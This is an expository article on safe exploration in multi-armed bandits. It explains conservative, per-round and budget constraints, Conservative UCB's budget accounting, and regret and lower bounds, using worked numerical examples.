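# Safe and Conservative Bandits and Safe Bayesian Optimization as Minimal Models of Safe Exploration

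## What does safe exploration mean in a bandit problem?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner picks from a set of options, observes the result, and picks again. Its choice in one round doesn't affect which options are available in the next round or how good they are. Safe exploration is the problem of finding the best option while satisfying some constraint on loss or harm during the search. These aims conflict because the learner can find out about an option only by trying it, and an untried option may be bad.

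Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) traces the subject to 1933 and says it was originally applied to designing ethical medical trials, which should produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and sellers use them to set prices.

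### The loop, and why a good learner starts badly

The basic bandit problem has K options, called arms, and T rounds. Each arm a gives a random reward from a fixed distribution with an unknown mean μ(a). In round t, the learner picks an arm a_t, receives a noisy reward, and learns nothing about the other arms. When safety matters, the pick may also return a second noisy number, called a cost. For example, a drug dose produces both some benefit and some toxicity.

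The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost by not playing the best arm all along:

R(T) = μ*·T − (μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T))

Here μ* is the mean of the best arm, or of the best arm that satisfies the constraint if there is one. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. Good algorithms keep regret to roughly √T, or to a multiple of log T when the arms' means are clearly different.

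Learning from noisy rewards requires some limit on how extreme the noise can be, and most of the literature assumes it is sub-Gaussian. This means that the noise averages zero and that, for some constant σ and every number λ, the expected value of exp(λ × noise) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Extreme outcomes are then about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or rarer. Rewards confined to a fixed range always meet this condition. The average of n rewards from an arm therefore probably lies close to the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses a confidence radius of √(2 log T / n). Adding the radius to the average gives the arm's upper confidence bound, and subtracting it gives the lower one.

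The standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest upper bound. This is called optimism because the learner judges each unknown reward by its most favourable plausible value. An arm can have a high upper bound because it has given high rewards, or because the learner has hardly tried it and the confidence radius is still large.

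To see how this affects early earnings, suppose two arms have means 0.5 and 0.05, T is 1,000, and, for simplicity, every reward equals its mean. After one trial the radius is about 3.7, several times the range of possible rewards, so the difference between the arms barely affects which one UCB plays. It plays each arm three times in the first six rounds. Over all 1,000 rounds it plays the bad arm only about 40 times and loses about 19 out of a possible 500, which is a good result. But the bad trials are concentrated at the start. If the learner were required to have earned, at every moment, 90% of what the better arm would have yielded, it would break the requirement in round two and stay below it for roughly 250 rounds.

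No cleverer rule avoids this entirely, because before the first trial the learner has no data to distinguish a terrible arm from an excellent one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows the same pattern in experiments with learners that pick two items at a time and observe which one wins. In one test, an unconstrained learner had the lowest regret of the methods compared, but its performance relative to the existing default started at a ratio of 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about the first 190 rounds. A constrained version's ratio never fell below 1.014, but its regret was 2.69 times as high.

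### Three promises

What the learner should promise depends on what there is to lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford, at any point, to be more than 10% behind what its present site would have earned. The present site is the default arm, with mean μ₀, and the conservative constraint is

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1−α)·μ₀·t for every t from 1 to T

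with α = 0.1 in the company's case. A small α makes for a cautious learner.

Other harms do not average out. A good response in one patient does not make up for poisoning another. For these the per-round constraint is the natural one. If c(a) is the expected cost of action a and τ a known threshold, it demands

c(a_t) ≤ τ for every t from 1 to T

An early treatment, *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), points out that the safety limit depends on quantities the learner does not know. The learner therefore cannot identify all the safe actions and has to choose from a restricted set that it can be confident is safe.

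The total-budget constraint limits only the sum. If C_t is the cost incurred in round t and B the budget, then

C_1 + … + C_T ≤ B

Researchers call this setting bandits with knapsacks. A typical case is a shop with limited stock, where the run ends when the stock is gone.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) lists the same three as the main constrained settings in the bandit literature. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, distinguish them by whether the constraint depends on earlier rounds. Under a conservative or total-budget constraint, what the learner may do now depends on what it has earned or spent so far. A per-round limit does not depend on history.

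A ten-round example shows the differences. Suppose the default earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, so the required total rises by 0.45 each round. The learner earns 0.5 in nine rounds and 0.05 in one. Its final total is 4.55 in any order, which exceeds the required 4.5. Its running totals, however, depend on when the bad round occurs.

| After round | Required | Earned, bad round last | Earned, bad round first |
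|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| 9 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

The constraint holds throughout if the bad round comes last, but if it comes first, the constraint fails immediately and the learner doesn't catch up until round nine. Each ordinary round adds 0.05 to the learner's slack and the bad round uses 0.40, so eight ordinary rounds must come first. A conservative learner can therefore run the same experiments as one that ignores the constraint, as long as it runs them later.

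If nine of ten rounds have a cost of 0.4 each and the other has a cost of 0.9, the total is 4.5, which is within a total budget of 5. But the round with a cost of 0.9 violates a per-round limit of 0.5, and neither reordering the rounds nor choosing lower-cost actions later can undo that violation. Meeting the per-round limit, however, guarantees meeting the total budget, because ten rounds at no more than 0.5 each add up to at most 5.

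The types can also be combined. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least a fraction 1−α of the default's. The ten-round record fails that test in either order, because extra reward from earlier rounds no longer counts.

### What the learner has to know beforehand

Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge. Liaw and Plaut (2026) illustrate this in *Learning When Not to Learn* with the "Heaven or Hell problem". A learner faces two untried actions, one with unbounded reward and the other with unbounded loss, and can only guess which is which. Every safety guarantee therefore depends on assumptions, and most methods need three things.

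The learner needs a known safe action to start from, because the safety guarantee must hold from round one, when there are no data. Pacchiano and colleagues call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" in their per-round setting. For a conservative learner, the default arm is the known safe action. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) supplies one through its dosing model, although it may appear to do without one. In that model, cost scales with a known function of the dose that is zero at dose zero, so giving nothing is always safe.

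The learner also needs a way to infer the safety of untested actions from tested ones. It may assume that cost is a linear function of an action's known features, so that trying one action gives information about all the others. Or it may assume a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast cost can change with the distance between actions. Suppose the data show that a tested action has a cost of at most 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 2. Then every action within a distance of 0.1 is also safe, since its cost can be higher by at most 0.2. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) gives the equivalent rule for a safety score that has to stay above a threshold. Safe Bayesian optimization, a related family of methods, often makes such inferences with Gaussian processes, which give a prediction and an uncertainty for every point.

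Reasoning about cost is pessimistic here, because an action counts as safe only if its highest plausible cost is within the limit. The actions that pass this test make up the certified safe set. Many algorithms for per-round constraints then choose optimistically from this set, taking the action with the highest plausible reward.

If the arms are unrelated, the learner cannot learn about one by trying another, so it cannot certify any untried arm as safe. It can still try an unknown arm once it has saved enough slack. In the ten-round example, a default round adds 0.05 of slack, and a round with an unknown arm uses at most 0.45 if rewards cannot fall below zero. Nine default rounds therefore save enough for one trial of an arm about which the learner knows nothing. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, tracks slack using confidence bounds. Liaw and Plaut observe that work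 relying on a safe fallback generally assumes both a bound on the harm of any one step and a fallback that satisfies the constraint with a known amount to spare. Both assumptions matter. Without the bound on harm, a single loss could exceed any amount of saved slack.

The last requirement is that all the confidence bounds hold simultaneously in every round. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check of a sample of fixed size. A bandit learner checks its intervals every round, and its past rewards determine how many samples it has from each arm. An interval with a 5% failure rate, checked 1,000 times, would fail 50 times on average. Slivkins imagines each arm's T rewards written on a tape in advance and requires the bound to hold for the first reward, the first two, the first three and so on. If it does, the bound is valid however many rewards the learner has seen from that arm.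 The bounds need to be only modestly wider, because their width grows slowly as the allowed failure probability shrinks. For Slivkins's radius, the probability that any bound fails for any arm in any round is at most 2/T², provided there are fewer arms than rounds.

### Averages and actual outcomes

Most of the guarantees concern expected reward or cost, μ(a) and c(a), rather than the noisy outcomes, which can be very different. Suppose the default gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean reward is 0.5, so it always satisfies the conservative constraint in expectation. But after one round, its realised reward is 0 in half of all runs, below the required 0.45. A constraint that had to hold for realised reward in every run would therefore rule out the default itself.

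*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) nevertheless gives a guarantee of this kind that holds with certainty. It assumes that the default gives a known constant reward and that no reward is below zero. The learner tries another arm only if it would still meet the requirement if that round's reward were zero. With the numbers above, it plays the default for the same nine rounds before its first trial, but afterwards every lucky draw adds to the slack. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) instead requires that the sum of the shortfalls μ₀ − r_t, where r_t is the reward received, never exceed a fixed budget B. Rewards above μ₀ refill the budget. The number of trials has to be capped separately, since a learner with a good arm could otherwise keep sampling forever.

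Dragazis and Pacchiano measured how often the realised cost exceeds the threshold when an algorithm limits only the expected cost. In synthetic tests with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, this happened in 13% to 24% of rounds, compared with 0.02% for their own algorithm, which leaves a margin for noise. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours their algorithm, because the other was never designed to control individual outcomes. But the same problem can arise with any algorithm that limits only the expected cost, because the most rewarding permitted action is often right at the limit. If that action's average cost equals τ, symmetric noise pushes the realised cost over τ about half the time.

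The analysis separates two error probabilities. The first, δ′, covers the learner's uncertainty about the average cost, which matters less as data accumulate. The second, δ, covers the noise in a single outcome, which remains in every round no matter how much data the learner has.

The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost or reward satisfies the constraint in every round of a run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs meet the constraint throughout. The guarantee doesn't limit how often or how badly the remaining runs violate it. Guarantees that average over runs are even weaker. For example, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) limits expected cumulative loss against a baseline to an amount that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, but a single run can lose far more.

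### Why the model is minimal

In a bandit problem, the learner may not know which actions are safe, but its actions do not change the situation it faces next. However bad a round is, the next one offers the same arms, and a default action that was safe before is still safe. Bandits therefore separate one difficulty of safe exploration, not knowing which actions are dangerous, from another, that actions have later consequences.

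Once actions change the state of the world, falling back on the default is less simple. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that playing the baseline may not immediately rebuild the learner's slack, whereas in a bandit it always does. According to Kim and colleagues, the learner in such problems must also be able to reach a safe situation without passing through an unsafe one, and be able to get back from it. Bandit theory usually makes errors recoverable by assuming bounded rewards. With changing states, as Liaw and Plaut explain, theorists typically add either a periodic reset or the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, and irreversible actions violate that assumption.

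*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) teaches the simpler case first, presenting UCB for bandits before extending the idea to problems with many states. Wu and colleagues described their setting as much simpler than reinforcement learning and offered it as a new approach to safe exploration in that field.

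## How can a learner try new options without falling below a default?

The company in Wu and colleagues' example could protect its revenue with an A/B test, a common experiment that would send a tenth of its visitors to untried page designs and the rest to its present site. If no design can lose money, expected revenue stays at or above 90% of the present site's. But the share remains a tenth, however well a new design does, until someone ends the test. It is hard to know when to do that, because telling the best design from a close second can take a very long time, while stopping early gives up some of the possible gain. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, tries new designs as often as the 10% test at first, then more often as the data show that they earn enough.

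### The budget

The algorithm keeps a running account of slack, called the budget. After t rounds it is

Z_t = μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) − (1−α)·μ₀·t

The budget Z_t is the expected reward earned so far minus the amount required so far, so the conservative constraint holds as long as Z_t never drops below zero. Playing the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, and playing any other arm a changes it by μ(a) − (1−α)μ₀.

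Suppose again that the default's mean is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the required total rises by 0.45 a round. On average, the default adds 0.05 a round to the budget and an arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15. An arm with mean 0.4 takes away 0.05, and an arm that earns nothing takes away 0.45. An arm with mean 0.47 is worse than the default, but it still adds 0.02 and so never endangers the constraint.

The learner cannot calculate Z_t exactly because it doesn't know the means of the new arms. Wu and colleagues first describe a naive way around this, called BudgetFirst. It relies on a theoretical bound R, which UCB's regret over n rounds stays within with high probability. BudgetFirst plays the default until it has saved R, then switches to UCB permanently. If the bound holds, UCB falls at most R behind the best arm, and therefore at most R behind the default, so the savings cover the loss. Playing the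 default saves αμ₀ per round, so saving R takes R/(αμ₀) rounds.

BudgetFirst satisfies the safety constraint, but it starts by building up enough budget to cover every loss UCB could incur over the entire run. This is more than it needs, because UCB soon finds better arms, which refill the budget. It also requires the length of the run in advance.

### Conservative UCB, round by round

Conservative UCB saves only enough for the next trial. Let K be the number of alternatives to the default, and N_i the number of times the learner has played arm i so far. In each round t, the algorithm does the following:

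1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for the mean of every alternative. Wu and colleagues assume that all means lie between 0 and 1, so the algorithm replaces any negative lower bound with zero. If the default's mean is known, both of its bounds equal μ₀.
2. It finds the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm that ordinary UCB would play. Call this arm the candidate.
3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing the candidate. To do this it values every past play of an arm at that arm's current lower bound, adds the candidate's lower bound for the coming round, and subtracts the required total (1−α)μ₀t.
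4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

The table shows these steps for the first twenty rounds of the example. "Guaranteed" is the expected reward the learner can be sure of, counting the candidate's reward as zero.

| Round | Default plays so far | Trials so far | Guaranteed | Required | Budget bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 | default |
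| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 | default |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.05 | −0.05 | default |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.00 | new arm |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 4.50 | 4.95 | −0.45 | default |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 | new arm |

As calculated earlier, the learner must play the default for nine rounds before its first trial. In round 11 it is back where it started, even if the trial went well, because one noisy reward gives very little information about an arm's mean. With four alternatives and δ = 0.0001, the confidence radius after one trial is about 4, on a scale where means run from 0 to 1. The lower bound therefore stays at zero, and the trial adds no credit toward the next one, which has to wait until round 20. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) describes the constraint as letting a learner explore roughly once in every 1/α steps.

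This slow phase can be long. Suppose one of the four alternatives has a mean of 0.6, the other three have means of 0.4, and, for simplicity, observed averages equal true means. With the sharper of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for the confidence radius, the 0.6 arm needs 48 trials before its lower bound rises above zero, and UCB tries each of the other arms about 27 times in the meantime. Those roughly 130 trials take about 1,300 rounds, because the learner plays the default nine times out of ten.

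After that, exploration gets easier. Step 3 values all past plays at the current lower bound, so each new trial of the good arm also raises the value assigned to earlier ones. After 200 trials the lower bound is about 0.30, and the learner can count on about 61 units of reward from plays it first valued at zero. After about 790 trials the lower bound passes 0.45, which is enough to meet the requirement on its own, so the learner can play the good arm without first building up a surplus.

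When the candidate fails the test, the learner may have safe choices other than the default. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked why the algorithm doesn't choose the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar change, falling back on the arm with the highest lower bound. They recommend it in practice because that arm adds at least as much to the budget as the default and loses less reward. They argue that, in theory, it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues later built an algorithm on a rule much like the reviewer's in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020).

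### How much regret the promise adds

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

L grows at most logarithmically with n. The proof assumes sub-Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Ordinary UCB already has regret of order √(nKL), so the safety guarantee adds KL/(αμ₀), which grows with n only through L. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the whole regret by 1/(αμ₀), giving √(nKL)/(αμ₀).

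To compare Conservative UCB with BudgetFirst, take K = 4, n = 10,000 and L = 10, keep μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and drop constant factors. Ordinary UCB's regret is then about 630, and the safety guarantee adds 800, so Conservative UCB's total is about 1,430. BudgetFirst's is about 12,600, which is more than the number of rounds. BudgetFirst would still be playing the default to build up its budget when the run ended, so it would never try a new arm. In a run of a million rounds with the same L, the totals are about 7,100 for Conservative UCB and 126,000 for BudgetFirst.

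The proof works by counting how often the learner plays each arm, assuming that all the confidence bounds hold, which has probability at least 1−δ. Under this assumption, the learner is safe because it plays a new arm only if the lower bound on the resulting budget is at least zero, so the true budget is at least zero too. Playing the default can only increase the budget.

To bound the regret from the alternatives, let Δ_i be the difference between the best arm's mean and arm i's mean. Arm i becomes the candidate only if its upper bound is at least the best arm's mean. But its upper bound is at most its own mean plus twice the confidence radius, and the radius is at most √(L/N_i). Therefore Δ_i ≤ 2√(L/N_i), so the learner plays arm i at most about 4L/Δ_i² times. Each play adds Δ_i to the regret, for a total of at most about 4L/Δ_i. The same argument works for ordinary UCB.

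It remains to count the default rounds, N_0. Consider the last round in which the learner plays the default. It does so because the budget test has just failed, even though the earlier default rounds have put αμ₀N_0 into the budget. On the learner's pessimistic accounting, the new arms must have used up all of that. Leaving out constant factors and small terms, this gives

αμ₀·N_0 ≤ S_1 + … + S_K, where S_i = N_i·((1−α)μ₀ − μ_i) + √(L·N_i)

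S_i is the largest amount by which arm i can have reduced the calculated budget. It combines the arm's true effect on the budget with an allowance for uncertainty, √(L·N_i).

If arm i earns less than the required rate, every play drains the budget, but the learner gives up on the arm after about 4L/Δ_i² plays, so S_i never exceeds the order of L/Δ_i. If arm i earns more than the required rate, its plays actually add to the budget in proportion to N_i. The allowance for uncertainty grows only with the square root of N_i, so S_i rises at first, peaks and then falls. For the arm with mean 0.6 in the example, the peak is about 29 units after roughly 200 trials. The learner needs about 580 default rounds to cover that peak, even though the arm is better than the default. Much of the reward lost to the safety constraint comes from this delay in recognising good arms.

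Combining the cases bounds each S_i by a multiple of L/max(Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i), where Δ_0 is the default's distance from the best arm. Either Δ_i or Δ_0 − Δ_i must be at least half of Δ_0, so the number of default rounds is at most of order KL/(αμ₀Δ_0). Each of those rounds loses Δ_0, so their total loss is at most of order KL/(αμ₀). The learner may play a default only slightly worse than the best arm for a long time, but it loses little in each round.

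Wu and colleagues consider the gap-dependent bound more informative than the worst-case bound. Suppose the default is 0.01 below the best arm and every other alternative is 0.3 below it. The learner discards each bad arm quickly, so each adds only a thirtieth as much to the penalty as the best arm does. However, no algorithm can explore much when α is very small. If α is 1/n, the total slack over the whole run is about μ₀, enough for a single trial of an unknown arm. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than a logarithmic factor.

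### Simulations

The theorem's constants are large, so it is little help in predicting how the algorithm performs in short runs. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the problem used above: a default with mean 0.5, one better arm with mean 0.6 and three worse arms with means of 0.4. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/n, their bound with all its constants is about 6,500. Playing one of the worst arms in every round would lose only 2,000, and always playing the default would lose 1,000.

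The first experiment used runs of 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. The second kept α at 0.1 and varied the run length up to 100,000 rounds. Each data point averages about 4,000 simulated runs. Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero, as the theory predicts. With α at 0.1, its average regret per round came close to that of ordinary UCB in the longer runs.

They also compared it with Unbalanced MOSS, from Lattimore's *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015). The user sets a regret target for each arm, which is how much the learner may lose if that arm turns out to be the best. Like UCB, the algorithm scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. An arm with a low target gets a larger bonus and a smaller deduction from its score, so setting a low target for the default favours it throughout the run.

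Unbalanced MOSS did very well on expected regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds, because it never checks a running total. Its guarantee covers only the expected loss by the end of a run of known length, so it can explore at the start, when information is most useful, whereas Conservative UCB has to wait. A company that looked only at its annual accounts might well prefer Unbalanced MOSS, but one that could run out of cash in the first week could not use it.

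The test problem is mild because its three bad arms earn only 0.05 less than the required rate, so even a careless learner falls behind slowly. The results are therefore better evidence of how much regret the constraint adds than of how well it protects the learner. Garcelon and colleagues later traced most of the added regret to loose lower bounds. A version that could check the constraint exactly had almost the same regret as UCB.

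*Conservative Dueling Bandits*, a newer paper on a related setting, finds that staying safe increased regret moderately. In its second pair of learners (the first was described earlier), the conservative learner never fell below 99.1% of the default's running total, and its regret was 1.39 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. Always playing the default was also safe, but it had 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret.

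### When the default's mean is unknown

So far we have assumed the learner knows exactly what the default earns. That is reasonable for a website that has run for years, but less so for a recent one. Wu and colleagues give a version that learns μ₀ as it goes. It keeps confidence bounds for the default, as it does for any other arm, and changes the budget test.

The unknown μ₀ affects both the reward earned and the reward required. The default has earned N_0·μ₀ and the constraint requires (1−α)·t·μ₀, so the difference is (N_0 − (1−α)t)·μ₀. If the bracket is negative, the new arms have to make up the shortfall, which is largest when μ₀ is high. To be cautious, the algorithm therefore replaces μ₀ with its upper confidence bound. If the bracket is zero or positive, the default rounds alone satisfy the constraint, whatever μ₀ is.

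The first trial therefore comes no later than before. With α = 0.1 and t = 10, the bracket after nine default rounds is 9 − 9 = 0, so the learner can try an unknown option once, whether the default earns 0.5 or 0.05.

Not knowing μ₀ hinders the learner later, when it tries to explore more than a tenth of the time. Suppose it has played the default 600 times by round 1,000. The bracket is −300, so with a known μ₀ of 0.5 the new arms must have earned at least 150 in total. If μ₀ is unknown, its upper bound after 600 plays is about 0.67, and the new arms must have earned about 200. The difference shrinks as the learner plays the default more often. Not knowing μ₀ also raises the constant in the regret bound's main penalty term from 6 to 7, but the order stays the same. The difference between the two versions was also relatively small in the simulations. The version given μ₀ did better even at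 α = 1, where there is effectively no constraint, because it had one fewer arm to learn about.

### Expected and received reward

The theorem allows a failure probability δ, but a small adjustment turns its guarantee into one about the average over all runs. The learner sets δ to 1/n and replaces α with the stricter value (α−δ)/(1−δ). With α = 0.1 and n = 10,000 rounds, this value is 0.09991. Because expected rewards are never negative, the failed runs cannot bring the average below the required level.

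Neither version constrains the money actually received. The ICML reviewer objected that if a manager needs a certain amount of cash, the constraint should apply to actual rewards, not expected ones. The objection is sound, and another part of the same paper mostly answers it. There, Wu and colleagues let an adversary choose the new arms' rewards, between 0 and 1, instead of assuming that each arm has a fixed mean. The default pays a known, fixed amount. Without means, the budget has to count rewards received. Like Du and colleagues' later algorithm, the learner checks before each trial that the constraint would still hold if the reward were zero, so the constraint holds with certainty.

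Protecting the default carries a larger penalty when an adversary chooses the rewards. The penalty is of order KL²/(αμ₀)², and with αμ₀ = 0.05, the extra factor of 1/(αμ₀) alone multiplies it by 20. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could reduce it. Du and colleagues showed that the same check carries a much smaller penalty with ordinary random rewards.

### What the promise leaves out

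All these versions constrain only a running total, so none of them rules out a terrible action. If means could be as low as −10, the learner in the example would need 209 default rounds instead of nine, but it could then try even an arm that bad, because its total would still meet the constraint.

The learner's budget for lost reward also grows without limit. After 10,000 default rounds the budget is 500, and the constraint would allow more than 1,100 consecutive rounds with no reward. Conservative UCB is unlikely to do this, because it abandons an arm once the data show that the arm is bad. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) calls the accumulated budget a "budget reservoir" and notes that it makes the constraint weaker than a limit on each round. In simulations in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019), a version of Conservative UCB for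 linear rewards broke such a per-round limit early on, as its guarantee allows.

This weakness matters most when each loss falls on a different person. In Katariya and colleagues' example of film recommendations, the usual constraint lets a learner occasionally show someone a list of only terrible films.

A learner that recommends lists of films can spread its exploration across several lists. Each list keeps the default's films except for one, which the learner replaces with a film it wants to test. Over several lists, it can try every film that it would otherwise have shown together. Once the data show that a new film is better than one of the defaults, the new film joins the default list, so the baseline improves over time. With high probability, no list ever contains more than one film that is worse than its counterpart in the original default. However, the regret bound can grow with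 the square of the list's length, and the method works only when an action consists of parts that the learner can swap one at a time.

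## How small can the cost of protecting the default be made?

In the worst case, Conservative UCB's safety penalty of order KL/(αμ₀) is within the logarithmic factor L of the best possible. Wu and colleagues prove that, for given n, α and μ₀, every algorithm that meets the conservative constraint has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least the order of

max( K/(αμ₀), √(Kn) )

Unconstrained learners face the second term too. The first comes from protecting the default, and knowing μ₀ in advance does not remove it.

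### Where the lower bound comes from

The proof uses K + 1 problems that are hard to tell apart. In the first, every alternative is worse than the default by a small amount Δ. In each of the other K, a different alternative is better than the default by Δ and the rest are still worse.

A learner with low regret must play the arm rarely in the first problem and most of the time in the second, where it is the good arm. It needs at least about 1/(4Δ²) trials of that arm to tell the two problems apart. Each trial loses Δ in the first problem, so checking all K arms loses K/(4Δ). The constraint allows an expected loss of at most αμ₀n over the whole run, and the checks would reach this limit if Δ is K/(4αμ₀n). The learner therefore has to try some arm too few times, and it has high regret in the version where that arm is the good one.

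This argument uses only the constraint's limit on total loss by round n. A company that checks its accounts only at the end therefore faces the same lower bound as one that checks every day, but it is free to explore early, as Unbalanced MOSS does.

Because the bound is a maximum and not a sum, it doesn't show that every safety promise adds to regret. With K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5, n = 10,000 and the proof's constants, the safety term is larger only when α is below about 0.006. For a promise as loose as α = 0.1, the theorem doesn't rule out that protection adds almost no regret.

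### When protection is cheap

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) sharpened the lower bound in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. For K arms, their safety term is of order

KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is again the default's distance from the best arm. With K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, the older term is 80 whatever the default's quality. The new one is about 53 if the default is 0.1 below the best arm, 13 if it is 0.01 below, and less than 2 if it is 0.001 below.

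The upper bound for Conservative UCB also depends on the other arms. Its penalty is at most about

(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over all alternatives of Δ₀/max(Δ_i, Δ₀ − Δ_i)

In the earlier example, the default is 0.01 below the best arm and the other alternatives are 0.3 below it, so the sum for 20 alternatives is only about 1.6. If all 20 lay between the default and the best arm, the sum would be at least 20.

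Wu and colleagues argue that in such cases the learner can still explore when α is very small. Their formula does not quite support this, because the best arm always contributes 1 to the sum and so keeps the penalty at or above 6L/(αμ₀). A step in their proof gives a better result by limiting what the best arm can take from the calculated budget to L/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)), which adds only about LΔ₀/(4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) to the regret. This has the same form as Yang and colleagues' lower bound. Protection therefore adds little regret when the bad arms are clearly bad and the default's gap is well below αμ₀, the slack that one default round adds.

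### One set of weights for all actions

A penalty proportional to K is a problem for an advertiser with thousands of advertisements, especially if the best one differs from visitor to visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) replaces the separate arms with a linear model. Each action has d known features, which may depend on the visitor, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights θ are unknown but the same in every round. The default can be a rule that picks different actions for different visitors.

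Their algorithm, CLUCB, estimates θ by least squares and builds a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true θ in every round with probability at least 1−δ. It picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Before playing it, the algorithm calculates the lowest total reward that any θ in the ellipsoid would give for all its non-default plays, including this one. It adds the known reward from default rounds and plays the action only if the sum meets the requirement.

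Taking the worst case of the total reward is less pessimistic than taking the worst case of each action separately. Suppose action A has expected reward 0.5 + w and action B has 0.5 − w, and we know from the data only that w lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Each action could be worth as little as 0.1, so separate lower bounds guarantee only 0.2 for playing both. But any w that lowers one reward raises the other by the same amount, so the expected total is exactly 1.

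For a default with constant mean and gap, the extra regret is of order d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), up to logarithmic factors. This is Yang and colleagues' expression with d² in place of K, so ten features add about as much regret as a hundred unrelated arms. For a fixed δ, the extra regret does not grow with the length of the run, because the slack from good actions eventually outgrows the allowance for uncertainty, as it does for a single good arm under Conservative UCB.

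Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB on 100 arms, each with four random features, and used the tenth-best arm as the default. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds at any α they tried. The unconstrained version broke it in many rounds, especially when α was small.

They also give a version for a default whose mean is unknown. It compares a lower bound on the learner's earnings with an upper bound on the default's, and its extra regret is of order d²Δ₀/(αμ₀)². *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) instead subtracts 1−α times the default's features from the action's features, which makes each round's effect on the budget a single linear quantity. Errors that affect both sides can then partly cancel. The learner may also start with a reserve R₀. In the running example, where the required total rises by 0.45 a round,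 a reserve of 0.45 would allow a trial in round one. The reserve weakens the guarantee, because the learner's total may then fall short of the usual requirement by that amount. The learner can use past data to improve its estimates but cannot count past earnings toward the budget.

### Measuring the total directly

CLUCB and Conservative UCB both work out what the learner has earned from estimates of what each action is worth. Garcelon and colleagues point out that the learner already has a direct measurement, the sum of the rewards it received. The noise in that sum averages zero, so the expected total is probably not far below it. For m non-default plays, their test deducts

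σ√(2m·log(3m²/δ)) + (2/3)·log(3m²/δ)

from the received total. Only the next action still needs a worst-case θ.

The deduction is smaller because bad luck on one arm tends to offset good luck on another. If the learner has tried each of four arms 100 times, separate allowances for the arms add up to roughly twice a single allowance for all 400 trials. The ratio is about √K for K equally tried arms and about √d in the linear model.

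Garcelon and colleagues combine this test with the selection rule mentioned earlier, playing the most promising action that passes. They could not prove that this improves the order of the regret, but it reduced regret substantially in their simulations. They simulated 70 random problems with ten arms, α = 0.05 and a million rounds. On the problem where their method helped least, the new test alone cut Conservative UCB's regret by 43%, the new selection rule alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. In a test with simulated users based on real joke ratings, their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

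### Checking only at set times

A manager may review results every few days instead of after every visitor. Garcelon and colleagues adapt their algorithm to a constraint that applies only every M rounds. Before each trial, the learner calculates whether it would meet the requirement at the next checkpoint if it played the default from then on.

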